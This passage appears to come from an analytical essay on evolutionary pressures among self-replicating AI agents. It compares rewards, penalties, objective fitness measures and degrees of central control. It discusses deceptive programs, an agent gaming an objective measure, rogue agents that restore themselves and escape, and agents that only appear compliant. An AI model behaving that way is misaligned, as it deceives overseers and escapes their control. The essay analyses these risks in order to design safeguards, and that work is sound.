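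### Rewarding compliance

Penalties favour compliance only within a limited range. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao also ask whether selection could favour helpful agents without penalties. Their mechanism depends on shared failures, which disable a whole lineage at once. Helping is a disadvantage in normal times, but it becomes an advantage after a failure if people restore mainly the instances that have been helpful.

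Suppose a shared failure happens in 2% of generations, and helping people reduces an instance's successors by 10%. A lineage that never helps dies out at the first failure, if people restore only helpful instances and it cannot restore itself. A lineage in which every instance helps survives but grows 10% more slowly in normal generations. The lineage that does best in the long run has 20% of its instances helping. In general, selection favours a helpful share of

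p/k − (1 − p)(1 − s + h) / (2s − 1)

where p is the chance of a shared failure and k is what an instance loses by helping. People restore a helpful instance with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. The lineage's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of people's capacity to restore it, is h. If the formula gives a negative number, selection favours no help at all. The table keeps p at 2% and k at 10%.

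| Accuracy of restoration (s) | Helpful share if h is 0 | Helpful share if h is 10% | Helpful share if h is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

People therefore have to restore the right instances more than about 85.5% of the time, even if the lineage cannot restore itself. If the lineage's capacity to restore itself exceeds about a fifth of people's capacity to restore instances, even perfect accuracy is not enough.

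Both limits assume that instances act independently, but thousands of copies of one model may not. If all instances make the same choice in each generation, the lineage has no helpful minority to protect it. Even with perfect accuracy, selection then favours helping only if the lineage's capacity to restore itself is below about 0.6% of people's.

Ordinary rewards look more promising than rescue. Suppose people also give extra computing power or money to instances they judge helpful in normal times, and each reward is worth a share B of the instance's normal output. If these judgements are correct with probability s, and helping uses up a share k of normal output, selection favours helping by every instance once (2s − 1)B is at least k. When judgements are 90% accurate and helping uses up 10% of output, a reward of 12.5% is enough.

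Lo and Zhao tested 400,000 random combinations of inputs to see how often selection would favour enough help to meet their condition for human survival. Restoration alone did so in 2.4% of combinations, even though they assumed that lineages could not restore themselves. Adding a reward of 20% raised this to 36.4%. They chose the input ranges for illustration, so these figures aren't probabilities, but they suggest that everyday rewards encourage help more than a promise of restoration does.

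Agents can also outgrow their dependence on people, and rogue agents that can already restore themselves have little reason to earn anyone's help. In the model, if investing in self-repair becomes productive enough, selection switches abruptly from favoring helping to favoring self-repair. Growth in the number of agents can have the same effect if people's capacity to restore them stays fixed. People may also stop checking which agents deserve restoration, since checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. In the model, this happens through natural selection among people, which is very slow, but a company could cut its inspection budget quickly.

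Good behaviour that depends on control erodes when the control ends, unless something else favours it. Suppose helping reduces an agent's reproduction by 5% and people stop distinguishing between helpful and self-directed agents. The ratio of helpful to self-directed agents then falls by 5% in each normal generation. After 50 generations, which is one human generation in Lo and Zhao's example, the ratio is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%, of its original value.

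This erosion is easy to miss at first. If 99% of agents were helpful when control ended, 88% still are after 50 generations, but only 37% after 100. Lo and Zhao found a similar delay in simulations where people kept restoring mainly helpful agents. The average helpful share was at least 87% during the first 50 generations, although selection was moving the populations towards long-run shares of 20% to 48%. An operator who relaxes controls and sees little change should therefore keep measuring.

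There is little evidence from real language models. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, placed 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a small simulated world where they had to gather food and could trade and fight. In one run they attacked each other 76 times. In another, where they could also reproduce and some agents chose among offers from others, they made no attacks. Pasichnyk concludes that competition for mates removes aggression.

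The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. Agents needed the same amount of food per turn in both runs, so a greater need for food can't explain the difference. The mating world had different rules, a smaller grid and 40 turns instead of 60, and Pasichnyk ran it only once. It was also dangerous, as seven of its 19 agents died. More importantly, the same model chose every action. Offspring inherited attributes such as strength but not strategies, so the behaviour was the model's response to its situation, not an inherited change. At most, the result suggests that an environment's rules can affect how agents behave before any selection takes place.

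### Basing copying on objective measures

Rewards and penalties both depend on someone judging agents correctly. Harris suggests relying less on judgement by basing copying on how well a program performs a well-defined computing task, rather than on what people think of the program or its successors. A program may be able to win over a human evaluator, but that wouldn't change how long it takes to finish the task. Harris would also put an upper limit on fitness.

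A limit on the fitness a program can be awarded can also remove the advantage of cheating. In the earlier example, the best honest program had a fitness of 1.0, and a deceptive one reached 1.3. If the operator awards no more than 1.0, both receive 1.0 and selection no longer favours the deceptive program. This works only if the operator knows roughly what honest work can achieve. Cheating still brings an advantage if the limit is too high, and selection stops improving the programs if it is too low.

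The main objection to Harris's advice is that programs can game objective measures too, as an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Many qualities people want, such as honesty, also have no well-defined computing task to test them. The advice suits tasks whose results a separate program can verify, such as mathematical proofs, as long as the agents can't reach that program. For other tasks, it mostly replaces the risk that agents will persuade a judge with the risk that they will manipulate a score.

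### Absolute control or moderate incentives

In its summary of the paper, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research demands complete, central control, which goes further than any of these measures. In the paper's less one-sided abstract, Müller and colleagues propose restricting replication, but also treating variants of a model as genetic material and changing selection pressures so that deception is a disadvantage. Their critics Boudry and Friederich disagree with them about how much control is enough, but also accept some, since their case for domestication depends on people deciding which systems reproduce.

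A company can come close to absolute control in its own clusters, where it decides what runs. Absolute control worldwide would require authority over every computer that can run a capable model, including gaming computers that already hold published weights. Müller and colleagues themselves see a trade-off between usefulness and controllability, which gives every developer a reason to relax control. Moderate incentives don't need to reach every machine, but they do need accurate tests and agents that depend on something people can withhold, and neither is assured.

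Whoever held absolute control would decide which AI systems could exist, and could shut down those of competitors or critics. One stolen signing key or bad decision could affect every lineage at once. Dividing the authority among several bodies would reduce these dangers, but it would also let agents and their owners look for the most lenient one.

Enforcing any strict rule also requires people to be able to manage without AI. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, penalties favour compliance over open self-direction only if at least 40% of people keep that ability. People who keep it reproduce 30% less in normal times, so selection preserves enough of it only if AI systems fail badly in at least about 12% of human generations. The figures are arbitrary, but the problem is plausible, because more reliable AI makes it harder to justify paying people who could do without it.

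The domestication of dogs suggests that control can be effective without being complete. An article in Human Progress points out that dogs have become docile because people kill dangerous ones or prevent them from breeding. Cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them roam and choose their own mates. But an animal that bites does so openly, and breeders never had to deal with dogs that hid their aggression until they had bred.

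The strongest argument for absolute control is that a single failure could be irreversible. Boudry doubts this. In a comment on his blog, he points out that computer viruses and worms have spread since the 1980s without bringing down civilisation, and he expects the security industry to fight escaped AIs constantly. This is reasonable evidence about software that spreads but can't redesign itself, though much weaker for agents that can.

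The harm from a failure also depends on how well people have prepared. If a government relied on absolute control, the first lineage to escape might face responders who had never removed one. Under moderate incentives, small failures would be more common and responders would get regular practice, but agents that only appeared compliant could become the majority before anyone noticed. Strictness should therefore depend on what an escaped agent could do. For agents that can't run without a provider's account, moderate penalties and quick suspension are probably enough. For agents that could carry their own weights, rewrite themselves and pay for their own machines, near-complete control inside the developer's clusters seems justified, even if absolute control elsewhere is neither possible nor desirable.
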